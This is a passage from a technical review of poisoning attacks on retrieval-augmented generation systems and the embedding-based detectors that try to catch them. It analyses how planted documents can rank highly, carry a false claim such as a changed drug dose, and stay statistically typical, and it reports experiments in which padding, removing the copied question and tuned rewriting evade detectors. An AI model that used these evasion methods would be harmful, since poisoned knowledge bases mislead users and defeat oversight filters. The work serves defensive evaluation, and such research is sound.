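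| SCAn | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 6.9% |

Two of the defences failed even against Blend, which wasn't designed to evade them. SPECTRE caught nearly all the poisoned samples from both older attacks but almost none from the adaptive ones. After SPECTRE cleaned the data, Adaptive-Patch still succeeded on 94.8% of test images with the trigger.

Hiding the poison made the attack less effective. Without any defence, Blend succeeded on 89.0% of test images and Adaptive-Blend on 76.5%. As the attacker added more correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found less of the poison, but the attack also worked less often. The main tests used 150 mislabelled images. With around 1,000, the defences began to find them again, because the network learned a strong response to a pattern that appeared so often.

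The adaptive attacks left some difference between poisoned and clean images, which Qi and colleagues found by using the true labels to fit the best dividing plane. The defences missed this difference, so their results were worse than the total variation limit required. A defender, however, doesn't have those labels.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

In each of these fields, detectors that did well against existing attacks failed once someone designed an attack to evade them. Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers must test a defence against attacks designed specifically to evade it. Earlier work on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes that make a trained classifier mislabel them, had pointed to the same conclusion. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that they could bypass ten methods for detecting such images. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and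 colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already attempted this kind of testing, so a weak version of it can be as misleading as none.

As in the attacks by Koh and colleagues, a serious tester writes the detector's score and threshold as a constraint, then searches for the most harmful poison that satisfies it. If the attacker can influence the data the detector learns from, the tester refits the detector with the poison included and searches again. The tester then reports how much harm the poison still does, because an attacker may have to weaken the poison to hide it, as Adaptive-Blend did.

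A detector that survives such a test may still fail against an attack found by a better search. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore argue for certified bounds, which also cover attacks nobody has tried. A successful attack is more conclusive because it proves that the detector can fail.

### How far the comparison with retrieval holds

The total variation limit applies unchanged to document detectors because it holds for any kind of data and any way the attacker uses them. Kloft and Laskov's bound also applies to a detector that measures distance from a centre and keeps learning, because it concerns how the detector moves, not the harm that follows.

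Steinhardt and colleagues' bounds on the damage from poisoning do not carry over to RAG systems. A classifier fits one set of parameters to all its training data, so thousands of clean examples limit the influence of each poisoned one. A RAG system does not fit parameters to its collection, so only the other documents retrieved with a poisoned document can limit its influence. Five PoisonedRAG passages make up about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but they can fill all five places in the retrieved set for their target question.

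Average error is also the wrong measure of the harm. If a system answers 10,000 questions equally often and an attacker controls the answer to one of them, the average error rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. A guarantee that it will rise by no more than one point would hold, even though users who ask that question would get the attacker's answer every time.

The attack by Geiping and colleagues is a closer parallel because it has a single target, but it still works by shifting a trained model. Even at 0.05% of ImageNet, the attacker has to alter more than 500 photographs. An attacker on a retrieval system may need only one document, which leaves the defender much less evidence to combine. In the normal example above, judging 100 documents together almost guarantees detection, while judging a single document has a hit rate of 13%.

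Qi and colleagues' explanation for latent separability also does not apply to retrieval. Their poisoned images stand out because the network trained on them and learned the trigger. The encoder in a RAG system has normally finished training before the attacker writes anything, so it has not learned any response to the poison. A poisoned document gets an unusual embedding only if its text is unusual in a way the encoder already represents.

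In another respect, the retrieval attacker has the harder task. Geiping and colleagues could spread their attack over hundreds of photographs, each with a change too small to notice and none containing the false label. An attacker who plants a single document has to put the whole payload into it and still get it retrieved. These requirements limit the attacker's choice of the distribution Q, and the earlier experiments don't measure how much less typical they make the document.

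## Whether a document can be retrievable, harmful and typical at once

A poisoned document needs a high rank for its target query and a payload that changes the answer. If either requirement forced its embedding away from those of clean documents, a distance-based detector would have something to find. A short argument suggests that neither does:

1. The detector scores a document from its embedding alone.
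2. At least one clean document that the retriever returns for the target query scores below the threshold.
3. The attacker can write a text that carries the payload and has nearly the same embedding as that clean document.
4. Documents with nearly the same embedding have nearly the same similarity to the query and nearly the same score.

If all of this holds, the attacker's text ranks beside the clean document, and both pass the detector. In the hospital example, the clean document would be the leaflet on a heart drug, and the attacker's text a copy with a different dose.

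Every distance score described so far uses only embeddings. The argument does not cover defences that read the text, check who wrote it, or compare the retrieved documents with one another.

Some of the clean documents for a query may have unusual scores, particularly if the reference set contains little on their subject, but the attacker needs only one that passes the detector. Suppose a query returns five clean documents and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of one half, independently of the others. It would flag all five only about 3% of the time, and in those cases it would remove the correct answer as well as the poison.

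Two doubts remain. A suitable text may not exist, and a small change in the embedding may cause a large change in the score. Both are easier to judge once we know how unusual a document must be to rank highly.

### How much distance a high rank requires

Suppose a document must reach similarity t with the query q to enter the retrieved set, where t is above the average similarity of clean documents. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the clean embeddings. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any embedding x satisfies

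[q·(x − μ)]² ≤ (qᵀΣq) · (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

The last factor is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a document with q·x = t, it is therefore at least

D_min = (t − q·μ)² / qᵀΣq

and the point μ + (t − q·μ)Σq / qᵀΣq attains this minimum. Here q·μ is the average similarity of clean documents to the query, and qᵀΣq is the variance of that similarity. D_min is thus the squared number of standard deviations by which t exceeds the average.

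In the two-dimensional example, document B at (0, 3) is the least unusual point with a similarity of 3 to a query at (0, 1). Its squared distance is 3²/1 = 9. For a query at (1, 0), along the axis on which clean documents vary more, the same similarity requires a squared distance of only 3²/9 = 1.

Each clean document in the retrieved set also has a similarity of at least t, and so a squared distance of at least D_min. A threshold strict enough to keep every poisoned document out of the top k would also remove every clean document already there.

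In high dimensions, D_min is small compared with the squared distances of clean documents. If clean embeddings are normally distributed in 384 dimensions, their squared distances average 384 with a standard deviation of about 28, and 95% are below about 431. If similarities to the query were also normally distributed, a document would have to be about 4.6 standard deviations above the average similarity to rank among the top five of the 2.7 million texts in the Natural Questions collection. Real collections contain documents about the query's subject, so a document would need a higher similarity than that, but even at 6 standard deviations D_min is only 36.

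A defender could flag a score of 36 as suspiciously low, because clean documents almost never lie so near the centre in this many dimensions. The attacker can avoid this by keeping ordinary values in the other 383 directions, which add 383 on average and bring the total to about 419. That is higher than the scores of about nine in ten clean documents, but below the threshold.

The figure of 419 is an average. If the attacker took the other 383 values from a random clean document, about a third of the resulting points would score above 431. The detector would catch those, but an attacker who can compute the score would discard them and keep a point that passes. If the other values contribute their average amount to the score, a document can be up to 6.9 standard deviations from the mean along the query direction in 384 dimensions, and up to 8.2 in 768, before it crosses the 95th percentile.

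### Unit-length vectors, fewer directions and local reference sets

Many retrievers scale every embedding to length one. D_min is still a lower bound, but a unit-length document may not be able to reach it. The fixed length also means that a document far out along the query has less length left for the other directions. In the extreme case where embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, the mean is zero and every coordinate has variance 1/384, so every unit-length vector has a squared Mahalanobis distance of exactly 384. This includes a document with a cosine of 0.8 to the query, which lies 15.7 standard deviations out in that direction. Real embeddings are less evenly spread. If clean documents vary little along the query's direction, any document very similar to the query must have a large Mahalanobis distance, whether it is poisoned or a clean document that answers the query.

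The formula for D_min needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so it holds for data that are not normally distributed. The average clean score also equals the number of dimensions for any distribution, but the threshold depends on the distribution. A collection with many unusual documents has a higher 95th percentile, so a poisoned document can score higher without being flagged. Gaps between clusters help a defender who uses a neighbour score, but an attacker can avoid the gaps by keeping the poisoned document close to a clean one.

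A defender can score fewer directions to give the attacker less room to make a poisoned document look typical. The table shows a document that is 6 standard deviations from the mean in the query's direction and average in every other scored direction.

| Directions scored | 95th percentile of clean scores | Score of the document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 10 | 18 | 45 |
| 100 | 124 | 135 |
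| 384 | 431 | 419 |

A detector that uses up to about 200 directions flags the poisoned document, but only if the query's direction is one of them. Clean documents that answer the query also lie far out in that direction. A score based on that direction alone is therefore little more than the retriever's own ranking, and flagging the highest scores would discard the most relevant documents. Leaving the direction out spares those documents, but it is the only direction in which the poisoned document must be unusual to rank highly.

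A reference set limited to documents on the query's subject makes a high similarity to the query look normal. Suppose similarities to the query average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08 across the whole collection, and 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05 among documents on the subject. For a document with a similarity of 0.70, D_min is 39 against the whole collection and 4 against the documents on the subject. Other differences increase the distance more with the limited set, because leaflets on one drug differ less than leaflets on all drugs. An exam question with a phone number attached would probably stand out more clearly, but a leaflet with a changed dose might not.

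### Finding a text with the wanted embedding

A point in the embedding space is useful to an attacker only if some text has an embedding near it. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured how close a text can get to a chosen search query while carrying an unrelated message. Each passage was a fixed toxic statement followed by 100 tokens that a search algorithm chose using the encoder's parameters. They tried 50 queries on each of nine encoders, and the passage ranked first every time. On the five encoders that use cosine similarity, the cosine between passage and query averaged 0.83 for one and at least 0.95 for the other four. Without the added tokens, the statement never reached the top ten.

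A passage that close to a query is not typical. Clean passages lie much further away, about 70 degrees from the question in Xian and colleagues' tests with Contriever. An attacker who wants to look ordinary should therefore avoid the query, as the *CamoDocs* attack does. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack that targets an existing document instead. It generates text whose embedding is as similar as possible to that document's but whose words are as different as possible. The generated text is nonsensical, though closer to natural text than the passages from earlier attacks.

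Having to use real text limits how closely an attacker can match an ideal embedding. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), an attack specified ideal vectors and then searched for texts to match them. The texts reached an average cosine of only 0.77 to those vectors, but they still poisoned 92% of the targets and, 67% of the time, got past a gate that screens new documents. These texts were gibberish, but fluent documents that combined the query's phrasing with a planted claim did equally well.

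Research on embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its vector, provides evidence for both sides. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones word for word from a commercial encoder's vectors, though the texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the main meaning of texts without training a separate model for each encoder. The methods compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) all need access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their vectors.

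An attacker could use inversion methods to find a text with a chosen vector. But if that vector belongs to a clean document, plain inversion returns something like that document, so the search must also require the text to contain the payload. Exact recovery is encouraging for the defender because it means that the vector of a short text encodes individual words, so a changed dose could in principle be visible in it.

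*SilentRetrieval* (2026) aims to produce documents that rank high, change the answer and read as fluently as ordinary text. With one poisoned document per query on Natural Questions, its documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries and changed 57.5% of the answers. Human reviewers flagged them somewhat more often than clean documents. These results show that a document can be retrievable, harmful and fluent at once, but they do not test whether it can also be typical, because the attack's objective has no term for distance from the clean collection.

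Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an attack was less successful when its passages had to look typical. On retrievers that use the inner product, their passages had much longer embeddings than clean ones, so a filter on embedding length removed them. When they changed the attack to penalise embedding length and ran the filter again, the surviving passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of new queries about a chosen concept, compared with about 0% for older attacks. Making the text fluent reduced success much less. On a cosine retriever, versions of the attack designed to produce natural text kept most of their success after a fluency filter. Both tests used passages aimed at many queries at once, which is harder than aiming at one.

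### One query or many

A document aimed at one query can sit among the clean documents for that query. A document aimed at many unrelated queries has to be close to all of them, and there is a limit to how close it can be. Let m be the average of n unit-length query embeddings, and let c be the average cosine between two different queries. The average similarity of a unit-length document x to the queries is x·m, and

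x·m ≤ ‖m‖ = √[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

For a single query, the limit is 1. For 1,000 queries with c = 0.1, it is 0.32, slightly below the similarity between clean passages and their own questions in Xian and colleagues' work. For 1,000 queries on one subject, with c = 0.5, it rises to 0.71.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's results on a collection of 8.8 million web passages follow this pattern.

| Target | Passages planted | Queries with a planted passage in the top ten |
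|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100% on all nine encoders |
| Unseen queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter | 10 | More than half, on six of nine encoders |
| Unseen queries about anything | 100 | 5% to 20% on most encoders |

They also calculated how often ideal vectors would be retrieved if no text had to match them. For queries about one concept, the actual passages achieved most of that rate on every encoder. The positions of the queries therefore limited retrieval more than the difficulty of finding words to match the vectors.

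How often a poisoned passage is retrieved depends heavily on the encoder. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a single planted 50-token passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen Natural Questions queries with Contriever, but for no more than 1% with four other retrievers. It took 500 passages to reach half of the queries on all the retrievers. Passages that also had to carry a fixed piece of misinformation were retrieved much less often, even with Contriever. One such passage reached 11.7% of queries, and ten reached 59.6%. Passages made for one encoder rarely worked on another.

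Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, used a different encoder, GTR. With one passage, their strongest attack reached 58.8% of queries on NFCorpus, a medical collection, but only 1.3% on Natural Questions, which covers many subjects. They also tested two attacks on datasets other than the ones they were made for, and neither reached more than 1.8% of queries. In Zhong and colleagues' tests with Contriever, by contrast, 50 passages reached at least 69% of queries on every other dataset. Ben-Tov and Sharif call Contriever unusually vulnerable, so success rates measured on it alone exaggerate how easily one document can reach many queries.

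A topic-spread check can reveal documents that serve many queries. In Habler and colleagues' check, planted documents aimed at all queries scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those aimed at one subject scored 0.06.

Attackers who don't know the exact wording of a question fall between these cases. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants one document without any knowledge of the queries. The attacker starts from a genuine document, invents different kinds of users, generates questions they might ask about its facts, and works those questions into fluent prose. The planted document has to be close to many questions, but that need not make it look abnormal. Any good leaflet on a drug is also close to many questions, because most questions about the drug resemble one another.

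*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) describes a larger attack that targeted a whole topic by planting 40 documents in a collection of about two million. Filtering strict enough to remove half of the planted documents also removed about 512,000 clean ones, or 25.6% of the collection.

### Whether a false claim leaves a mark

An embedding is computed only from a document's text, so it can record what the document claims but not whether the claim is true. A sentence that names a company's chief executive, for example, keeps the same embedding after that person resigns and the sentence becomes false. At most, a detector could flag a document for disagreeing with the clean ones, or for being written the way false documents tend to be.

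A detector can pick up a factual disagreement only if the embedding moves when a fact changes. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, measured this movement on 8,327 short passages from sources such as Wikipedia and research abstracts. For each passage, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact altered, for example beryllium in place of magnesium, and a rewrite that preserved all the facts. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites, and the altered copy was the closer of the two in 99.6% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which accounts for part of the gap, but 0.992 is extremely close even without that comparison.

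Adeola's encoder produces 320-dimensional vectors. If they have length one and are centred near zero, a cosine of 0.992 corresponds to a distance of about 0.13, and the average variance per direction is 1/320. A shift of 0.13 is then about 2.3 standard deviations in a direction of average variance, which is within ordinary variation. In a direction with a hundredth of that variance, the same shift is 23 standard deviations and would add about 500 to a score whose 95th percentile is about 363 for normal data. A covariance-based detector could then catch the copy despite its high cosine. Because cosine treats all directions alike, finding out which case applies requires testing the detector on edited documents.

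Other measurements agree that small edits move embeddings little:

- Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that raises an alarm when the cosine between an instruction and its rewritten version drops below 0.60. Changing "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction about a study drug left a cosine of 0.96. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, but it was uninformative in general, since it raised no alarm on the 15 faithful rewrites either.
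- An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) starts with two versions of a sentence that differ only in the words "very well" and have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.
- Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 encoders questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differed only in the number. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.
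- Wang and colleagues give an example in which even reversing the order of a sentence's words hardly changes its embedding, so swapping two names in a document may change very little.

Embeddings often still contain information about reversals. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that changed equally many words, and the two best of nine encoder configurations separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, though each comparison used only ten pairs per condition. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines models that embed both images and text, and reports that putting "not" before the name of a concept moved the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The effect would presumably be far smaller in a document of several hundred words, where "not" makes up much less of the text.

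Two studies of hallucinations, false statements that language models produce by mistake, report geometric traces of falsehood. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) links different geometric signatures to vague answers, to confident answers in the wrong area of meaning, and to questions for which the embedding space has no relevant structure. A planted leaflet with the wrong dose fits none of these descriptions. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports that false answers are more scattered than genuine ones, but this difference appears only across a set of responses, which a defender looking at one planted document does not have.

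In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues that a false text should stand out only if its wording differs, because encoders learn to place texts together if they share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. To test this, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and compared the wrong answers with correct ones of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder.

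The results differ widely between subjects. The correct answer was closer in 88% of pairs for questions about how something in the world works, but in only 57% for questions whose answers follow a fixed template, such as descriptions of programming commands. A wrong account of gene editing, for instance, used words from protein folding, and those words moved its embedding. All the wrong answers came from one person, so the exact percentages may not generalise.

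Marín also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each have a true answer and a common misconception in similar words. Ranking the answers by their cosine similarity to the question gave an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers were longer and more cautious. An attacker who changes one fact in a genuine document adds no foreign vocabulary and keeps the original style, so a detector can use neither clue.

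A defender could try to train an encoder to respond to facts. After Adeola did so, the faithful rewrite was closer than the altered copy in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%. But in a separate test with texts in many styles, the share of correct sources among a text's nearest neighbours fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. Such an encoder would probably work better as a separate checking tool than as the retriever.

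Near-copies are open to a different kind of detection because they are too close to one particular document. Habler and colleagues' scanner looks for groups of near-duplicates, but it gives large groups less weight because ordinary collections contain many near-duplicates, such as revisions and standard forms. Deleting duplicates automatically is risky. Frias tested a filter from LangChain, a popular software toolkit, that treats documents as redundant above a cosine of 0.95, and it dropped the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. The cosine between two documents is the same in either order, so it does not show which one is genuine, and such a filter could delete the hospital's leaflet and keep the attacker's. If the filter keeps both, the retriever will probably return them together, and the generator will have to choose between two doses.

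## Distance to the clean collection when poison is rewritten to resemble it

An attacker can in principle write a document that is retrievable, harmful and typical at once, but experiments are needed to show how often such documents get past a real detector. Kumar and Sahaym tested Directional Relative Shift (DRS), a detector that measures how far a document's embedding has shifted from clean embeddings along the directions in which the clean ones vary least. DRS comes from *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG*, an unpublished manuscript that Xian, Wang and colleagues submitted to a 2025 conference.

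### Why look where clean documents vary least

The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which clean documents hardly differ, but it still adds up all the directions. DRS uses only those with the least variance. A simple score of this type is

s(x) = Σⱼ [vⱼ·(x − μ)]² / λⱼ

where the sum runs over the m directions vⱼ with the smallest clean variances λⱼ. If m equals the number of dimensions, s(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

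In the two-dimensional example, clean documents vary least along the second axis, where their standard deviation is 1. With m = 1, document B at (0, 3) scores 9, and no clean document scores above 1. Documents A at (4, 0) and C at (1.5, 0) both score zero.

Scoring documents only on the directions where clean embeddings vary least removes a lot of noise. Suppose clean embeddings are normally distributed in 384 dimensions, and poison adds 50 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, all in the 20 directions of least variance. At a 5% false-positive rate, the full distance catches about half of this poison, and a score limited to those 20 directions catches more than 99%. If the same shift lies in the other 364 directions, the limited score catches only 5%, the same rate at which it flags clean documents. An attacker who knows the detector therefore only has to imitate clean documents in those 20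 directions, instead of all 384.

### A covariance matrix fitted on too few documents

The directions of least variance are also the hardest to estimate. DRS was the covariance-based detector that Kumar and Sahaym fitted on too few documents in their early draft, as described above. With 199 documents and 384 dimensions, the sample variance is exactly zero in at least 186 directions. DRS selects the directions with the smallest variance, so new documents, clean or poisoned, tended to look like extreme outliers.

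This version flagged 52% of clean legal documents, 67% of financial ones and nearly all medical and general ones. It missed almost no medical poison because it flagged almost every medical document. The draft's second error was to apply a threshold taken from scores along one set of directions to scores along another.

The corrected version uses the same sample size as the DRS manuscript, taking the top 50 clean documents for each of 20 calibration queries, or at most 1,000 in total. Half of these documents define the directions, and the other half set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. The manuscript uses the same documents for both steps, which makes clean documents look too normal.

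The false-positive rate fell to between 3.5% and 15.4%, depending on the collection, and averaged 10.3%, although the threshold was meant to give 1%. The calibration queries were probably too few to cover the subjects of the test queries. Even 500 documents are a small sample for estimating variance in 384 directions. If clean embeddings varied equally in all of them, the smallest variance in such a sample would be about (1 − √(384/500))² = 1.5% of the true value. DRS would then be examining directions selected by chance. A larger sample might improve its results.

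### DRS against the original PoisonedRAG passages

Kumar and Sahaym compared ten defences, three of which were their own classifier set at different thresholds, on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents: general texts from Natural Questions, medical research abstracts, financial reports, and contracts cut into pieces of exactly 150 words. Each collection had 40 test queries, and for each query every defence judged the same ten retrieved documents. The general collection took its poison from PoisonedRAG's original passages. For the other three, they generated new poison from the published template.

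| Collection | Poison missed | Clean documents flagged | Poison missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 85.4% | 15.4% | 97.0% |
| General, copied question deleted | 93.0% | 16.4% | 99.5% |
| Medical | 70.0% | 3.5% | 63.5% |
| Financial | 83.3% | 9.4% | 90.4% |
| Legal | 81.6% | 12.8% | 89.7% |

In the general collection, DRS flagged 14.6% of the poisoned passages and 15.4% of the clean documents, so flagging at random would have worked as well. After the copied question was deleted, DRS flagged clean documents more than twice as often as poisoned ones. The AUROC fell from 0.539 to 0.450, so the poison tended to look slightly more typical than the clean documents. PoisonedRAG's passages were typical by this measure even though they weren't written to evade it.

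These results are far worse than the near-perfect detection that Xian and colleagues reported for their Mahalanobis score. The two evaluations used different scores, encoders and reference sets. Many of the poisoned documents in the earlier tests also changed subject halfway through, whereas PoisonedRAG's passages stay on the subject of the question.

The last two columns of the next table compare DRS with other defences by the share of poison that would reach the generator. Each figure is the defence's miss rate multiplied by the share of passages the retriever returned, which was 99% for the original passages and 93% for those without the question.

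| Defence | Clean flagged, question kept | Clean flagged, question deleted | Poison retrieved and passed, question kept | Poison retrieved and passed, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRS | 15.4% | 16.4% | 85% | 86% |
| RAGuard | 6.5% | 6.1% | 19% | 71% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9% | 15.3% | 0% | 7% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 11.7% | 4% | 16% |
| Near-duplicate filter | 0.5% | 0.9% | 67% | 92% |
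| Search for the copied question | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 82% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender did much better than DRS. Both compare the retrieved documents with one another, and PoisonedRAG's five passages per question still resemble one another after the deletion.

Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender on the original passages, this time on the five documents that the filters' own retriever ranked highest. With the copied question, an average of 4.79 of the five were poisoned, and all five were poisoned in 86 of 100 queries. In 84 queries, TrustRAG removed every document, including the poisoned ones, which left the generator with nothing to answer from.

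Without the question, only 2.40 of the five retrieved documents were poisoned on average, but the filters removed a smaller share of them. TrustRAG's removal rate fell from 99.0% to 85.0%, which raised the number of poisoned documents reaching the generator from 0.05 to 0.36 per query. RAGDefender's removal rate fell from 71.4% to 59.6%, but the number reaching the generator still dropped from 1.37 to 0.97 per query because fewer had been retrieved.

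### Copied questions and unusual lengths

Before running any defence, Kumar and Sahaym measured two features of the poison that could give it away. These were the share of poisoned documents that contain the target question word for word, and the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean collection. With the copied question in place, the share containing the question was 100% in all four collections. The share within the length range was 100% for the general collection, 91% for the financial one, and zero for the medical and legal ones.

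These two cues, length and the copied question, explain many strong results. In the medical collection, a rule that only counts words caught all the poison and flagged no clean documents. Several serious defences matched or nearly matched that result, but the test doesn't show that they used anything beyond the two cues. DRS missed 70% of the same poison, so it was not simply counting words, but a word counter would have protected the collection better.

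The cue that matters most varies by collection. Deleting the question raised the miss rate of the researchers' own classifier by 1 percentage point for medical documents and 42 for financial ones. Matching the poison's length to that of clean documents raised it by 98 points for medical documents and 1 for financial ones. A researcher who removed only one cue could mistake a classifier's reliance on the other for skill at recognising poison. The two measurements are better at predicting which collections are too easy than how well a given defence will work. They predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

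### Padding with clean sentences, shuffled words and invented words

Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical poison to the length of clean documents to remove the length cue. Padding also adds content, so a change in a detector's score could come from the length or the content. To separate the two effects, they used three kinds of filler: genuine sentences from the collection; the same sentences with their words shuffled, which kept the vocabulary but removed the meaning; and invented words of similar length. They left the poisoned text itself, including the copied question, unchanged.

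The table gives the share of poison missed, with the share of clean documents flagged in brackets.

| Defence | No padding | Clean sentences | Shuffled words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRS | 70.0% (3.5%) | 98.8% (3.5%) | 99.0% (3.8%) | 60.5% (3.4%) |
| Perplexity filter | 6.2% (0%) | 36.1% (0.3%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| RAGuard | 0% (11.5%) | 51.9% (10.3%) | 0% (11.0%) | 0% (11.2%) |
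| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% (1.4%) | 78.1% (1.7%) | 82.7% (1.3%) | 84.3% (1.9%) |
| RAGDefender | 0% (5.5%) | 40.5% (59.9%) | 15.1% (36.4%) | 0.5% (6.9%) |

The perplexity filter and RAGuard both measure how predictable a text is. Adding clean sentences made the poison more predictable on average, while adding shuffled words made it less predictable. The two detectors' misses in the second column therefore come from the filler's content, not its length. Kumar and Sahaym originally presented the perplexity filter's failure as a headline result but withdrew that claim after this test.

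DRS failed about equally when the filler was clean sentences or shuffled words, but it recovered when the filler was invented words. It evidently responds to the filler's vocabulary and hardly at all to its order or meaning. A rough model of why padding works treats an embedding as an average over a document's words. If the poisoned text supplied a fifth of the words, its deviation from the clean pattern would shrink to a fifth, and its contribution to a squared score to a twenty-fifth. The rest of the document is ordinary medical vocabulary, which looks normal. Invented words are abnormal themselves, so DRS could detect documents padded with them.

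In the test with clean sentences, RAGDefender caught 59.5% of the poisoned documents but also flagged 59.9% of the clean ones, so it could not tell them apart.

### Failed thresholds and failed rankings

A detector can fail because its threshold is wrong or because its scores no longer rank poison above clean documents. Moving the threshold fixes only the first problem. With clean sentences as filler, DRS had an AUROC of 0.536 and missed 97.7% of the poison at a 5% false-positive rate. With shuffled words, its AUROC was 0.526. The ranking had failed in both cases, as it had in the general collection before any padding.

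The classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained still ranked the padded poison well, but almost all of it scored below the threshold because the classifier had learned from its training examples that short documents are poisoned, and so treated longer ones as safer. When the researchers removed length from its inputs, the miss rate fell from 98.6% to 20.4% for poison padded with clean sentences, and from 98.8% to 2.6% for poison padded with shuffled words.

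A defender can reset the threshold using only clean documents, even without knowing which input is causing the problem. In one test, this reduced the classifier's miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and flagged another 1.5% of clean documents. After the researchers removed both the copied question and the unusual length, resetting the threshold barely helped. The AUROC was then 0.503, close to chance, so no threshold could separate poisoned from clean documents well.

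### Counting only poison that still works

Removing a cue may also spoil the attack, so Kumar and Sahaym count an evasion only if three conditions hold:

- the retriever still returns the edited document for its target query, after encoding and ranking it again;
- the payload is still in the text;
- the detector lets the document through.

The attack's success can depend heavily on whether the retriever returns the poisoned documents. With both cues removed from the medical poison, the classifier missed every poisoned document it received, but the retriever returned only 18% of the poison, so the attack succeeded for only 18% of the documents. The corresponding retrieval rates were 69% for financial documents and 50% for legal ones. Padding alone reduced retrieval much less. The retriever still returned 84% of the medical poison padded with clean sentences, and DRS missed 98.8% of what was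 returned, so about 83% of the planted documents were retrieved and escaped detection.

A harder test started from genuine passages. The researchers changed only the target fact and then matched the length, much as an attacker might copy the hospital's leaflet and change the dose. The results for their classifier were:

| Collection | Still retrieved | Missed by the classifier | Retrieved and missed |
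|---|---|---|---|
| General | 86.2% | 94.8% | 82% |
| Medical | 95.8% | 100% | 96% |
| Legal | 75.7% | 49.7% | 38% |

In the general collection, the classifier's AUROC was 0.518, close to chance. The classifier uses more information than DRS: besides each document's embedding, it uses the document's wording, length and relation to the other retrieved documents. However, it was trained on earlier poison and does not measure distance from clean data, so its failure does not prove that every distance score would fail on the same passages. Disguise can also make poison harder to retrieve, as happened in the legal collection when poison was padded to match the clean pieces, which all have exactly 150 words.

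The second condition requires only that the payload is still in the text. This doesn't establish that it will change the generator's answer, particularly when the claim sits in a much longer passage. Kumar and Sahaym ran a generator only on the unedited poison, using a very small model with half a billion parameters, and the attack succeeded 15% of the time. Their tests show that the edited poison reaches the generator, but give little evidence of how often it changes the answer.

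### How much weight these results can bear

Forty queries per collection leave a wide margin of error. If the passages for one query all pass or all fail together, the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points for a miss rate of 85% and about 14 for a miss rate of 70%. The change from 85.4% to 93.0% in the general collection could be chance, though a rise from 70.0% to 98.8% is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers ran each test with five random seeds but retrieved nearly the same documents each time, so agreement between the runs doesn't independently confirm the results.

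All the DRS results also come from a re-implementation and one encoder. The error in the early draft shows that the results depend heavily on implementation details, and a different encoder could separate clean and poisoned documents along other directions. On a collection of millions of documents, the retriever would have returned fewer of the passages without the question, so the attack would have looked less successful.

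Other features of the tests favour the defender. Kumar and Sahaym treat their results on template-generated poison as an upper limit on how well defences can separate poison from clean documents, because such poison is more regular than text an attacker would write. They also chose their edits without using the DRS score. The DRS manuscript reportedly proposes an attack that penalises the poison's own score to make it harder to detect. An attacker who did that should do at least as well as with the padding, which is one of the options available.

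Kumar and Sahaym tuned one attack, but only against their own classifier. The attacker could submit up to 500 versions of each document and learn only whether the classifier accepted them, and 97.7% of the documents got through. When the researchers ran the same documents through the other defences, the miss rates ranged from 6.9% to 100%, and the defence with the lowest rate also blocked almost all clean documents. Poison made for one detector can fail against another, so the miss rates would be at least this high if the attacker tuned the text to each defence.

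### Poison tuned against an embedding score

Gowda tested an attacker who knew MEMSAD's embedding score and threshold and rewrote poison to lower the score. MEMSAD, the filter for agent memory described earlier, flags entries that are too similar to past queries. It doesn't measure their distance to clean documents, and this difference affects what an attacker can do.

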